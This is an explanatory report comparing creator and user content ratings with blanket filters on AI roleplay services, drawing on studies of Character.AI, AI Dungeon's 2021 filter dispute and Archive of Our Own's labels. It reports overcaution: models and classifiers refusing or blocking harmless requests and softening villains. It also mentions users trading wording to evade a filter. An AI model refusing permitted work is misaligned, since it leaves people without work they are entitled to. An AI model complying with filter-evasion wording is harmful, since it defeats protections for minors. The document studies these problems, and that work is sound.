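# Self-declared content ratings as an alternative to blanket filters in AI roleplay

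## What users and creators declare in an AI roleplay system

AI roleplay is interactive fiction that a person writes in turns with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model plays a character or narrates a world. Operators, the companies that run these services, have to decide how violent, profane or sexual the model's writing may become. Many use a blanket filter, which sets the same content limits for every user regardless of age or preference. The alternative is to rely on what people declare. Creators can state how mature a character is, and users can state their age and how mature they want the text to be. Film distributors, game publishers and fan fiction writers have labelled finished works for decades, but in AI roleplay the label is chosen before most of the text is written.

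### How a character works

Much of the research concerns Character.AI, whose users make the characters by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields and their maximum lengths in letters: name (20), tagline (50), description (500), greeting (4,096) and definition (32,000). Only the name and greeting are compulsory. The greeting opens every conversation, and the definition holds backstory and instructions about how the character talks and behaves. Creators can also pick up to five tags. The form had no field for a maturity rating when the researchers recorded it in 2025.

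These fields work as a prompt, text that the model receives before it generates any. The user then types a line of dialogue or an action, and the model generates the next passage from the creator's text, the story so far and the new line. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service from the company Latitude, works similarly, but its creators publish scenarios (a setting and an opening situation) as well as characters. According to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, elements of the story go back to the model each time it generates a response.

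A creator's text influences what the model writes but doesn't fully determine it. Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, put its age in a single field of each, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions there were, the more likely the model was to give an age that appeared nowhere in the form. The test was small and used only one question, but it suggests that a creator who rates a character is vouching for a set of instructions, which will later be combined with a stranger's messages.

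### What people make

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) was the first large survey of these characters. Its crawler ran between July 2024 and January 2025. It started from the creators featured on the homepage, moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and took up to five random characters from each user. This collected data on 3,023,955 characters and 1,266,245 users. The analysis covers the 2,135,118 characters with an English greeting of more than 50 letters.

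The researchers estimate that between a quarter and just over half of these characters belong to a fandom, the following of an existing story, game or celebrity, depending on how strictly they count. The most popular character in the crawl was Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*, with 457 million chats. The top ten also included "Alice the Bully", "Billionaire CEO", "Psychologist" and a narrator who drops the user into an unknown world. Romance is common throughout, from shy school crushes and inattentive boyfriends to arranged marriages with mafia bosses. Some greetings are darker, including a recurring type in which another character catches the user self-harming and offers comfort.

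About 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the sample, account for more than 80% of all the chats. An operator with only enough staff to check the ratings of those characters would still cover most of the chats in the sample.

Kieserman and colleagues later ran a larger crawl of 5,761,412 characters and read 2,468 of them closely: 1,468 of the most popular and a random 1,000. They classed 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones as intimate, and 22% and 12%, respectively, as violent or abusive. The intimate category was broad, covering secret crushes as well as marriages, and the researchers found that the violent language was not especially graphic.

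More important, both crawls collected what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed, so they can't be used to measure how often a mafia romance turns explicit or a friendly character turns cruel. Lee and Joseph point out that a company could easily put a warning label on a greeting that mentions self-harm, but has much less control over the conversation after it.

### Adults who want more, minors who are there

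People want AI roleplay services to give adults creative freedom and to protect minors. Adults can buy a novel with sex and gore in any bookshop, and they see no reason why a story they help to write should be tamer. Kieserman and colleagues argue that any content rule has to take account of both aims.

They also read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss Character.AI. A small group of users complained that characters turned sexual without prompting, sometimes in the middle of a family story. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of users, and people with a grievance post more than contented ones, so the posts show that both complaints exist but are weak evidence of how widespread either is.

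Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half were between 13 and 17, and 59% made their own characters. These were some of the most devoted users, so the share of teenagers among all users may well have been lower. Still, some of the creators who would be rating characters were themselves minors, the readers ratings are supposed to protect.

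Families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million and intends to keep it running. The accounts of under-18s will not pass to the new owner, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs the approval of a bankruptcy court, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. Serving only adults is one way to resolve the conflict between the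 two goals, but it depends on the operator knowing which users are adults.

### Three declarations and a war story

An invented example helps to distinguish the declarations. A creator publishes a scenario set in a fictional war, in which the user plays a medic at a field station under a sergeant who swears in almost every line. One night a soldier comes in with a wound that the text describes in graphic detail. Later the medic and another officer, both adults, have a love scene. Many war novels contain all of this. The creator wrote only the field station and the sergeant, and the user and the model added the wound and the love scene in later turns.

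**The creator's rating** is a statement about a work. On AI Dungeon, anyone who publishes a scenario must rate it Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and an automatic checker also rates it. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* place realistic war stories and repeated strong language at Mature, suitable from 17. Brief sexual content can stay at Mature when it is not the main focus, but explicit encounters or a focus on gore move a scenario up to Unrated. The *Content Rating Guide* of ISEKAI ZERO, another roleplay service, uses the tiers SFW ("safe for work"), M17 and 18+, and has creators rate by the most mature element present. It lists a violent war story without sexual content as M17, but one explicit love scene would make it 18+. For Voyage, another Latitude product, the *Voyage Community Guidelines* base a world's rating on its overall tone and themes rather than on any single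 element. Even an honest creator therefore needs to know whether a rating describes a work's most mature element or the work as a whole.

This rating is used mostly by other users who are browsing, and by the operator, whose search filters depend on it. If it is false, someone opens a scenario they meant to avoid, or a scenario gets past an age gate. Latitude can correct and lock a false rating or stop the creator from publishing, and ISEKAI ZERO can reject the work or ban the account. A rating can also become wrong without anyone lying. The medic's creator could fairly have rated the field station and the sergeant for violence and language before any love scene existed. Some Character.AI creators seem well aware of this problem. Kieserman and colleagues found greetings with disclaimers that the creator did not fully control what the character might say.

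**The declared content level** is a user's statement of what they want to read, which the operator's software uses to limit what the model may generate. AI Dungeon offers three levels: Safe, Moderate and Mature. Latitude's guidebook likens them roughly to the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. The level applies to the whole account, and a scenario's rating doesn't change it. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that a player can open a Mature scenario on the Safe setting and the model will leave out the mature material. The community guidelines also state that ratings "do not limit what can happen in an Adventure", so a scenario rated Everyone can turn violent if the player's level allows it and the player steers it that way.

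Confusion is almost certain because "Mature" is both a scenario's rating and a user's setting, and the two do different jobs. The user's setting, or content level, expresses a preference, so it cannot be false in the way a rating can. But a user can choose it badly, or an adult can leave it in place when a child borrows the account. It can also fail if the model describes a wound in full detail to someone who chose Safe.

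**The declared age** is a factual claim about the user that nobody checks. On AI Dungeon, users make it only when they switch to the Mature level, by confirming that they are 18 or older. The operator relies on this confirmation, and so, less directly, do parents and regulators who expect the operator to keep adult material away from children. If a 15-year-old gives a false confirmation, the account works like an adult's and the content level no longer protects them. An accurate rating from the creator does not help much either, because labeling the war story as for older readers will attract some 15-year-olds to it.

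### What "replace" could mean

Without one filter for everyone, these declarations would have to let an adult read the whole war story and still keep its unsuitable parts from a 15-year-old. Whether they can depends on what happens to the filter, because "replacing" it could mean any of three changes.

An operator could remove the blanket filter. The model would then write whatever the story led to, within hard limits. These are prohibitions that no rating, setting or age check can lift, such as the one on sexual content involving minors. Users would pick scenarios by their ratings, much as readers pick a book by its cover and blurb. This approach gives adults the most freedom, but it relies almost entirely on the creator's rating, which does less than any other declaration to determine what the model will write next.

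An adjustable filter keeps limits but lets each user set them. One adult can choose a war story that describes a wound but has no love scene, while another can have both. The system then depends on the declared content level and on how closely the model follows it. The setting alone doesn't address age, since a teenager can change it as easily as an adult can.

The operator could also keep the filter only for some users, typically minors and perhaps anyone whose age is in doubt. If a declared age is good enough, this is cheap and private. Otherwise, the operator needs age assurance, meaning some way to check or estimate a user's age, and the system no longer relies on declarations alone.

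AI Dungeon has an adjustable filter, and only people who state that they are adults can use its top level. The creator's rating doesn't affect what the model writes. ISEKAI ZERO puts an age gate on its 18+ tier but not on M17, where it requires content warnings instead. A 15-year-old with an account there could open a war story with a wound and swearing, provided the creator had not included a love scene.

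## What blanket filters catch and what they block by mistake

A blanket filter is usually a series of checks, and every passage of the medic's war story would have to pass all of them. Filters vary by operator, but most combine the same few checks.

### The steps of a filter

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse certain requests by rewarding the responses they want and penalising others. Older models refuse with a set phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 replies in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models' refusals vary more and tend to include an explanation. An operator that rents its model from another company also gets the model's trained refusals.

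The operator writes instructions, which the model receives together with the character and the story. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests how well models follow such instructions. In its set for a fantasy villain, the model must stay in character through ordinary fictional conflict but calm things down at once if the player types the safeword "lantern", asks to stop, shows real distress, or says they are under 18 or want PG-13 content. Instructions are very easy to change, and an operator could write a different set for each user, but a model may not follow them.

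Operators add a classifier, a second model that scores text for a category such as sexual content or violence. It scores the user's message first. If the score passes a threshold the operator chose, the message never reaches the main model. A classifier also scores the reply, because an innocent message can lead to an explicit answer.

Once text is flagged, the operator can show an error, delete the passage, make the model write a new one or send the request to a different model. Some of the Reddit users Kieserman and colleagues studied complained that replies stopped halfway, sometimes just as a scene was reaching its climax. A user would see this if a classifier were scoring the reply while the model was still generating it.

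### Why fiction is difficult

When a sergeant in a war story threatens to shoot a deserter, his words are a threat, but whether the story approves of him depends on the surrounding text. Classifiers that score wording will therefore flag a lot of fiction, and the best large-scale evidence suggests they do.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to make public. A model classified about 34% of them as requests for fiction, and its labels closely matched the researchers' reading of 300 conversations. Two automatic tools had flagged 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic, compared with 17% of all conversations, which implies a rate of about 7% for the rest.

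Many of those flags were accurate, since 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit. But the tools also flagged at least 15,000 fiction conversations that were not labeled explicit. Some will have contained violence or abuse and others will have been flagged by mistake, but the totals don't show how many of each there were. One flagged turn was enough to mark a whole conversation, so long stories were more likely to be flagged. And 2% of the fiction users produced over 80% of the fiction conversations, so the figures mostly describe a small group of heavy users.

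Filters also have difficulty with context. A classifier that scores only the latest message can't take into account that the user established forty turns ago that the medic and the officer are both adults. It can also miss a real breach, because "yes, keep going" is harmless on its own but may not be after the previous paragraph. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on records of real failures and found that some couldn't take a whole conversation as input. It therefore tested those systems message by message and counted a conversation as unsafe if any message set off the filter.

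Systems that accept the whole conversation vary widely in quality. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares several on conversations written by people. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so guessing at random would score 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

Models can also misjudge a book because of its reputation. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked models about books that Americans have tried to remove from libraries and schools. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their responses, but only an estimated 60–70% of the books contained any, based on challenge records and a manual check of a fifth of the books. The models did not exaggerate violence in the same way. They apparently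 associated "restricted" with "sexual" more strongly than the facts justified.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a good classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. In a hypothetical roleplay service that handles 1,000,000 messages, 0.5%, or 5,000, break the rules. The classifier catches 95% of these breaches and wrongly blocks 2% of the 995,000 harmless messages, which gives 4,750 correct blocks and 19,900 wrong ones. About 81% of the blocks are mistakes, although the classifier has judged 98% of all messages correctly. Harmless messages outnumber breaches by 199 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on them produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

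If *b* is the share of messages that break the rules, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless messages it blocks, then the share of blocks that are mistakes is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*]. The table shows that, for the same classifier, this share depends heavily on *b*.

| Messages in breach | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
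| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 81% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 51% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |

Catching more breaches hardly reduces the share of blocks that are mistakes. If 0.5% of messages are breaches and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, 80% of its blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every breach. Wrongly blocking only 0.2% of harmless messages would reduce that share to about 30%.

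The real breach rate on a roleplay service is hard to say. The nearest published figure comes from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of general chatbot use in which a list of sexual terms matched about 0.45% of users' messages. That figure discounts some matches in very long messages, which were often pasted books, fiction or computer code. Without the discount, it was 0.57%. But a word match isn't a breach, and roleplay on a service full of mafia romances probably contains far more sexual material than general chat.

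The rate also depends on the rule. If an operator bans all love scenes, blocking the medic's scene is correct, even though the reader and both characters are adults. A declared content level could remove that sort of block by changing the rule for that reader, but it wouldn't make the classifier more accurate. An adult on the most permissive setting would face only the hard limits, and breaches of those are presumably rare. The top row of the table would then apply, and nearly every block this adult met would be a mistake, unless the operator had a much more accurate classifier for the few things it still prohibited.

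### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the prompts were harmless but looked dangerous. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. On XSTest, an older set of such prompts, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8%. On the newer and harder FalseReject, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. Developers seem to have largely fixed the mistakes that the old tests measure, so a low refusal rate on an old test is poor evidence that a model will handle subtler prompts well.

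Jordan also found that on OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, the classifier that Anthropic runs in front of its Opus 5 model blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused 6.2%. The classifier thus caused most of the lost answers, and retraining the model to refuse less would have recovered few of them.

What gets blocked can depend heavily on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on identical biology prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not closely track risk. Developers are especially cautious about biology, so the same rates shouldn't be expected for a love scene. But the spread suggests that an operator settles much of its content policy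 by choosing a model, before writing any rules.

All these tests use single questions with no earlier conversation, which makes them very unlike roleplay. The closest study of creative writing is *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had 18 models and model settings play 800 characters from fiction. There were 200 characters at each of four moral levels, which the researchers call moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a profile and a scene and had to act as the character. A judge model then listed every departure from the character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*, where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ the highest single severity and *T* the number of turns the character spoke.

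The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 and 2.71 for the two groups in between, and to 2.62 for villains. Deceitful, hypocritical and selfish villains lost the most points. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen is supposed to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 instead had her insult him until he lost his temper and threatened to send her home in pieces. The model didn't refuse the scene, but it failed to portray her as a schemer. Its version was also more violent on its surface than the original, and so more likely to set off a classifier.

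Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the weak villains, and they point out that the Claude models rank much lower for villains than for general conversation. They may be right, but the ranking isn't enough to show it. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max score lowest for villains, below every Claude model, and Yi and colleagues mention neither as an example of strict safety training. Testing the cause would require comparing versions of the same model with and without such training, which the study doesn't do. Scores also drop most between flawed heroes and egoists, though most content rules don't forbid plain selfishness. The models date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Still, the study shows a problem that refusal rates don't measure, since a model can soften a villain without refusing to play one.

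### What users write and what they complain about

Many of the characters people make on Character.AI involve the kinds of material that filters handle worst. Kieserman and colleagues found unequal power between the character and the user, such as a boss and an assistant, in 26% of the popular characters they read. They found a jealous or obsessive attachment in 18%, which partly overlaps with the first group, and 8% were members of the mafia or a similar group. A fifth belonged to a school setting, which the researchers took as a sign of a young audience.

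Some people used dark or emotional scenes for reasons that no classifier could infer from the text. One Reddit user replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes to practise better responses where nobody could get hurt. Another talked to parent characters for comfort.

Users' complaints suggest that Character.AI's filter blocked some content by mistake and missed other content it should have caught. One person found that it blocked cuddling and kissing, while others described explicit scenes that had got through and shared wording that would evade it. Someone else objected that characters could still make degrading remarks about gender and disability. The researchers also found that the form for creating characters rejected slurs and profanity by keyword but had accepted a character described as a pedophile, which was still online months after they reported it.

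In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) narrowed 1.38 million Reddit posts to 3,292, written between 2017 and August 2025, in which people described their own romantic relationship with an AI. Of these, 25.7% concerned the platform's rules and moderation, and only 6% were mainly happy accounts of the relationship. Posters were often unsure what the rules were. One wrote a sex scene with a character and found the next month that the filter deleted a kiss on the neck.

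Each year the odds that a post was about rules and moderation rose by 36%, and the odds that it was about a character's unwanted behaviour fell by 41%. Stricter filters would produce this pattern, but so would a change in who was posting, since the data begin with Replika, a companion app, and Character.AI users arrived only later. The sample leaves out anyone who uses roleplay for war stories or horror without romance. It also overlaps with the communities that Kieserman and colleagues read, so the two studies are not fully independent. In both studies, users resented unexplained changes at least as much as the limits themselves.

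### The AI Dungeon filter of 2021

The best-documented dispute over a roleplay filter involved AI Dungeon, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 in early 2021. A new monitoring system showed OpenAI that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude, the game's developer, to act. Almost nobody disputed the rule against such stories. According to AI Dungeon's own account, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude could either build a filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, and it built its own because OpenAI's ruled out sex and fantasy violence, which was too strict for an adventure game.

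The test began on 26 April, Utah Business reported, and Latitude didn't tell players. Some began getting an error stating that the AI didn't know what to say. The filter relied on a list of blocked terms, and harmless text kept matching it. TechSpot gave the example of a player who turned on an "8-year-old laptop". The app's rating on Google Play fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6.

Players grew angrier when they learned that Latitude's moderators would read flagged stories, including unpublished ones. Vice quoted a researcher who said almost half of players were involved in not-safe-for-work stories. Then, on 27 May, Latitude learned that about 100 snippets of players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. The contractor who leaked them was labeling examples for OpenAI, which needed people to read private fiction to improve its own detection of sexual text about children.

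The automatic system banned some players wrongly. Others lost their accounts over text that the model itself had generated, because its training data contained unsafe material. In August Latitude stopped the manual reviews. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a new agreement with OpenAI, under which Latitude would pass requests that set off OpenAI's filter to one of its own models instead of blocking the player, so the story would continue, though more slowly.

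A rating system would not have prevented any of this, since sexual content about children is a hard limit under any rating. The trouble came from using a crude filter to look for something rare (the top row of the table) and automatically punishing the people it flagged. Making the consequences of a flag milder calmed things down. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories, though it still limits what the model may generate.

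### Whether users move to looser services

A blanket filter protects fewer people than it seems to if it drives users to services with weaker filters, and there are signs that this happens. Chang and colleagues found that in posts complaining about moderation, users often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly because they considered them looser about erotic content. Several posters had given up on one company's product but not on AI companions. Kieserman and colleagues raise the same possibility for Character.AI's users and name Janitor.AI, SpicyChat and Crushon.AI as other sites with user-made characters.

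An older case is NovelAI, a writing service that promised privacy and creative freedom. It launched in late April 2021, at the height of the AI Dungeon dispute, and had 40,000 registered users within three months, according to marketing copy from CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power. CoreWeave doesn't say how many of them came from AI Dungeon. The timing suggests the dispute may have helped, but a new service making that promise might have grown anyway.

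None of these studies counted users who moved between services. Over 90% of the users in Chang and colleagues' data posted only once, so the researchers could not track them. It seems safe to conclude that some committed adult users leave over filters. How many do is unknown, as is whether teenagers leave at the same rate, which is the more important question for child protection.

### The case for one filter

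A blanket filter still has the advantage of needing no information about the reader. An operator that applies the same limits to everyone doesn't have to collect birth dates or scan faces, and it has no record of its users' ages that could leak. A 15-year-old also can't turn the filter off by ticking a box, and parents don't have to find the right setting.

A blanket filter is simple because it has one rule to explain and one threshold to test. The posters Chang and colleagues studied were already confused by a single set of limits that kept shifting, and several levels would give an operator more ways to confuse them. Although they have a lot of sympathy for people in these relationships, Chang and colleagues reject wholly unmoderated services.

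A filter can be worth using even when most of its blocks are wrong. In the invented example, it makes about 4.2 wrong blocks for every right one, so an operator should still prefer it to no filter if it considers one breach reaching a user more than 4.2 times as bad as one spoiled scene. Many people would put that ratio far higher for a 13-year-old shown an explicit scene. When the reader is 40 and chose the scene, blocking it prevents no harm, so there is no benefit to offset the wrong blocks.

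The argument for a uniform limit depends on how many minors are in the audience and whether the filter stops them. Many of the Discord users Blake and colleagues studied were teenagers, which is a strong reason for a uniform limit on a service like the one Character.AI used to be. But a teenager can learn the same workarounds that Reddit users trade, or open an account on a site with no filter. For an operator that has closed its service to under-18s, the argument depends almost entirely on how many of them still use it.

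## How fan archives use tags, ratings and warnings

Fan fiction is fiction that readers write about existing characters and worlds, and much of it is violent or sexual. On the best-known site for it, Archive of Our Own (AO3), writers label their own stories and readers decide what to open. The site does not filter stories by content. It held about 18 million works in late 2026 (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*).

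The Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit, runs AO3 on donations and mostly with volunteers. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that fans set it up partly because commercial sites repeatedly welcomed fan works while the sites were growing, then banned some of them later.

### Posting a story

Every story posted on AO3 must have a fandom, a language, a rating and a warning. The rating and warning indicate how strong the content is. There are five ratings. General Audiences stories should suit all ages, Teen and Up stories may be inappropriate for children under 13, Mature stories may contain adult themes, and Explicit stories may contain detailed sex scenes or graphic violence. Not Rated means that the writer has declined to choose, and it is also the default.

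The warning field has no default, so every writer must pick at least one of its six options. Four of them name a kind of content: Graphic Depictions of Violence, Major Character Death, Rape/Non-Con (non-consensual sex) and Underage Sex. "No Archive Warnings Apply", used alone, means the story contains none of the four in any detail. "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" means it may contain any of them.

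A rating indicates how intense a story is, while warnings identify specific content in it. A story can be rated Explicit because of a long torture scene or because of happy, consensual sex, and a reader can't tell which from the rating alone.

The list covers only four kinds of content because volunteers have to enforce it. According to AO3 (2009), the addition users requested most was "dubcon", or dubious consent. AO3 left it out because the term covers ambiguous cases by definition, and it did not want to penalise writers over what counts as dubcon. It also dropped a seventh option, for writers who wanted to warn about some content but not the rest, because users found it confusing.

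Everything else goes into free-form tags, where writers can type whatever they like. *Trigger Warnings* (2022) counted 9,705,174 distinct ones, including "slow burn", "jealousy" and "blood drinking", at a time when AO3 had about 8 million works. A search for any one wording would miss most of the relevant stories, so volunteers called tag wranglers link the tags that mean the same thing. In an example from AO3's *Who are the Archive's Tag Wranglers?*, one writer tags a couple as "Juvia Lockser/Lucy Heartfilia" and others put the names the other way round. A wrangler connects the two tags so that readers who filter by either find both, and each story keeps its writer's own wording.

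Tag wrangling takes a lot of work. Volunteers handled about 4.9 million tags in 2025, and AO3 (2026) reports an average of around 1,300 per volunteer in December, which implies some 460 wranglers. After four years of wrangling, AO3 had close to 160 wranglers and judged in an earlier post that the system could last. The system is still in use, with nearly three times as many wranglers.

### Labelling the war story

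Suppose the medic's war story were a finished piece of fan fiction, set in the world of some television drama, and the writer posted it in three chapters. After each chapter, AO3's rules would leave the writer these choices:

| Newest chapter | Ratings allowed | Warnings that satisfy the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The field station and the swearing sergeant | Any | Any, including No Archive Warnings Apply |
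| The wound, in graphic detail | Mature, Explicit or Not Rated | Graphic Depictions of Violence, or Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings |
| The love scene between two adults, in explicit detail | Mature, Explicit or Not Rated | As for the previous chapter |

On AO3, a rating applies to the whole story, so a graphic wound in a later chapter raises the rating even if the opening is harmless. Writers only have to rate what they have already posted, so a love scene planned for later doesn't count.

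The wound is a slightly borderline case for AO3's violence warning. The shooting happens before the chapter begins, so the reader never sees it, but the warning also covers detailed gore. In doubtful cases AO3 defers to the writer. If the soldier had become an important character and then died, the story would also need the Major Character Death warning or the opt-out.

The love scene adds no warning because both characters are consenting adults. A reader would see a violence warning and an Explicit rating, and could reasonably assume the rating referred to the wound. A considerate writer would mention the sex in the free-form tags, but doesn't have to.

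AO3's "Not Rated" also doesn't mean the same as AI Dungeon's "Unrated", which marks content too strong for Mature. A Not Rated story on AO3 could have no mature content at all.

### Declining to say and misleading

Writers on AO3 may decline to rate a story or warn about its content, but they may not label it as milder than it is. AO3's *Content Policy* treats the opt-out labels as always sufficient, so a writer who wants to keep a death secret can use one without breaking any rule.

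Mild labels are useful when writers have to select them deliberately. On a site where warnings are optional, a story without one might be harmless, or its writer might not have bothered to add one. On AO3, "No Archive Warnings Apply" is the writer's own claim about the story, and any reader can challenge it.

Ratings and warnings mean "may contain" (AO3, 2025). Readers can object when a story is stronger than its label but not when it is milder, so a writer can rate a gentle domestic story Explicit. This suits readers who want to avoid gore, though those looking for it may be disappointed.

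Readers who want to be sure of avoiding graphic violence have to exclude stories that carry the violence warning and also every story whose writer chose not to warn. Many stories in the second group presumably contain nothing these readers would want to avoid. As more writers opt out of warnings, these readers have less of the archive to choose from.

### The reader's side

A reader can exclude any rating, warning or tag from a list of stories. Excluding a tag also excludes any tags that wranglers have linked to it as synonyms or subtags. For example, excluding "Child Abuse" also hides stories tagged "Abused Children" (AO3, 2025). Readers can also exclude stories that have a particular word in the title, tags or summary, or mute a writer.

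A reader who opens a story labelled Mature, Explicit or Not Rated first sees a notice and has to agree to view adult content. Account holders can switch the notice off.

AO3 doesn't save filters, so a reader who is avoiding a subject has to remember to exclude it in each new search. AO3 suggests bookmarking a page of filtered results. AI Dungeon's content level, by contrast, stays with the account.

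### How volunteers correct a wrong label

AO3 doesn't check stories before they appear. It relies on readers to report wrong labels to its Policy & Abuse committee, which usually has 30 to 50 volunteers. One volunteer investigates and proposes a decision, and a second reviews it, according to the Organization for Transformative Works' *Policy & Abuse Committee*. If the writer appeals, a volunteer who had no part in the decision reviews the case.

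When a label is too mild, the committee emails the writer to ask for a change. If the writer does nothing, the volunteers set the rating to Not Rated or add the opt-out warning. To do this, they only have to establish that the mild label is false, without deciding whether the war story is Mature or Explicit or which warning fits. They never delete a story for a wrong label, and they rarely penalise the writer unless the writer undoes the correction or keeps mislabelling.

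Reviewing reports is still slow, and some take several months. If someone reports only that an 80,000-word story "contains rape", a volunteer has to search the whole story, so AO3 asks for a short quotation from the scene. A hundred reports about one story carry no more weight than one, and the duplicates slow down reviews.

The committee received about 47,500 reports and questions in 2025. Only 2% of them, roughly 950, were about ratings or warnings that were too weak. More than six times as many, about 6,200 (13%), were complaints about offensive content, which AO3 rejected because it allows such content. Most of the rest were about spam comments and posts that weren't fan works.

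### Whether the labels are reliable

Macy counted 16.7 million works in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, so 950 reports is about one for every 17,600 works. That ratio isn't an error rate, because many readers who find a wrong label will close the story and move on, AO3 asks people not to go looking for violations, and the published total doesn't separate reports that volunteers upheld from those they rejected. The figure suggests that wrong labels don't anger many readers enough to complain, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

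Writers have their own reasons to label accurately. In interviews for *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022), fan fiction writers said they tagged possible triggers so that people who would be upset stayed away, which reduced hostile comments. Tags also attract readers who want that kind of story, so an accurate label helps the medic's story reach people who like grim war fiction. A false label brings angry comments, and the writer has little to gain from it because AO3 hides nothing from adults and doesn't pay writers.

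Researchers also use these labels. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses 36 warning categories that earlier researchers derived from 41 million AO3 tags. Writers evidently warn about far more than the four things AO3 requires. *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022) tried to predict a story's rating from its text. But a model trained on writers' ratings can't show whether those ratings were right, because it is trained to reproduce them. A better test would have several readers rate a random sample of stories without seeing the labels, then compare their ratings with the writers'.

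The system also depends on people knowing how it works. Minkel describes a large influx of readers with few connections to the fan communities that produced the stories. When writers began leaving another site, Wattpad, for AO3 in August 2026, some AO3 users feared the newcomers would report stories they found distasteful. According to Parrish (2026), in *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus*, AO3 answered that it would not change what it allows and does not count reports when deciding on removals.

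### Whether warnings spare readers distress

A warning might help a reader avoid a story, or prepare for it and be less upset. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly with short notices like those a lecturer might give before a difficult text.

The evidence on whether warnings prepare readers for upsetting material is fairly discouraging. In 2020 Payton Jones, Benjamin Bellet and Richard McNally published an experiment in which 451 trauma survivors read passages from world literature, some with warnings and some without. They found no evidence that the warnings helped, even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma. In 2023 Victoria Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined twelve studies in a meta-analysis and found that warnings made no difference to how upset people were by the material, but reliably made them more anxious beforehand.

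The warnings in those studies either had no effect on whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to. Matthew Kimble and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 96% of the students in their experiment read a passage about physical and sexual assault even though they had a warning and could have read something else.

These findings count against the claim that a warning makes a grim story easier to bear, but they have much less bearing on filters. The students were offered one passage and one alternative, in a study they had agreed to take part in. A reader on AO3 can exclude a subject before any story about it appears, and has millions of others to choose from. Readers can't be upset by a story they never see. The experiments also measured average effects, and a label that only one reader in fifty uses could still matter a great deal to that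 reader.

This is a reason for a roleplay service to focus on exclusions that work and to expect little from a notice at the start of a chat. If a notice makes some people more curious, it may also attract the 15-year-olds it was meant to turn away.

### Helping readers choose and keeping minors out

AO3's labels help people choose what to read, but they don't keep minors out, and AO3 doesn't check ages. Account holders must be at least 13, or older in some European countries, and AO3 suspends accounts it finds belong to underage users. But people can read most of the site without an account. A visitor of any age can open an Explicit story after one click, unless its writer has restricted it to account holders.

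AO3 (2025) does not intend to introduce age verification and opposes laws that require it, which it regards as a threat to privacy and free speech. It expects readers to heed the labels. The site has no filter that parents can set to stay on.

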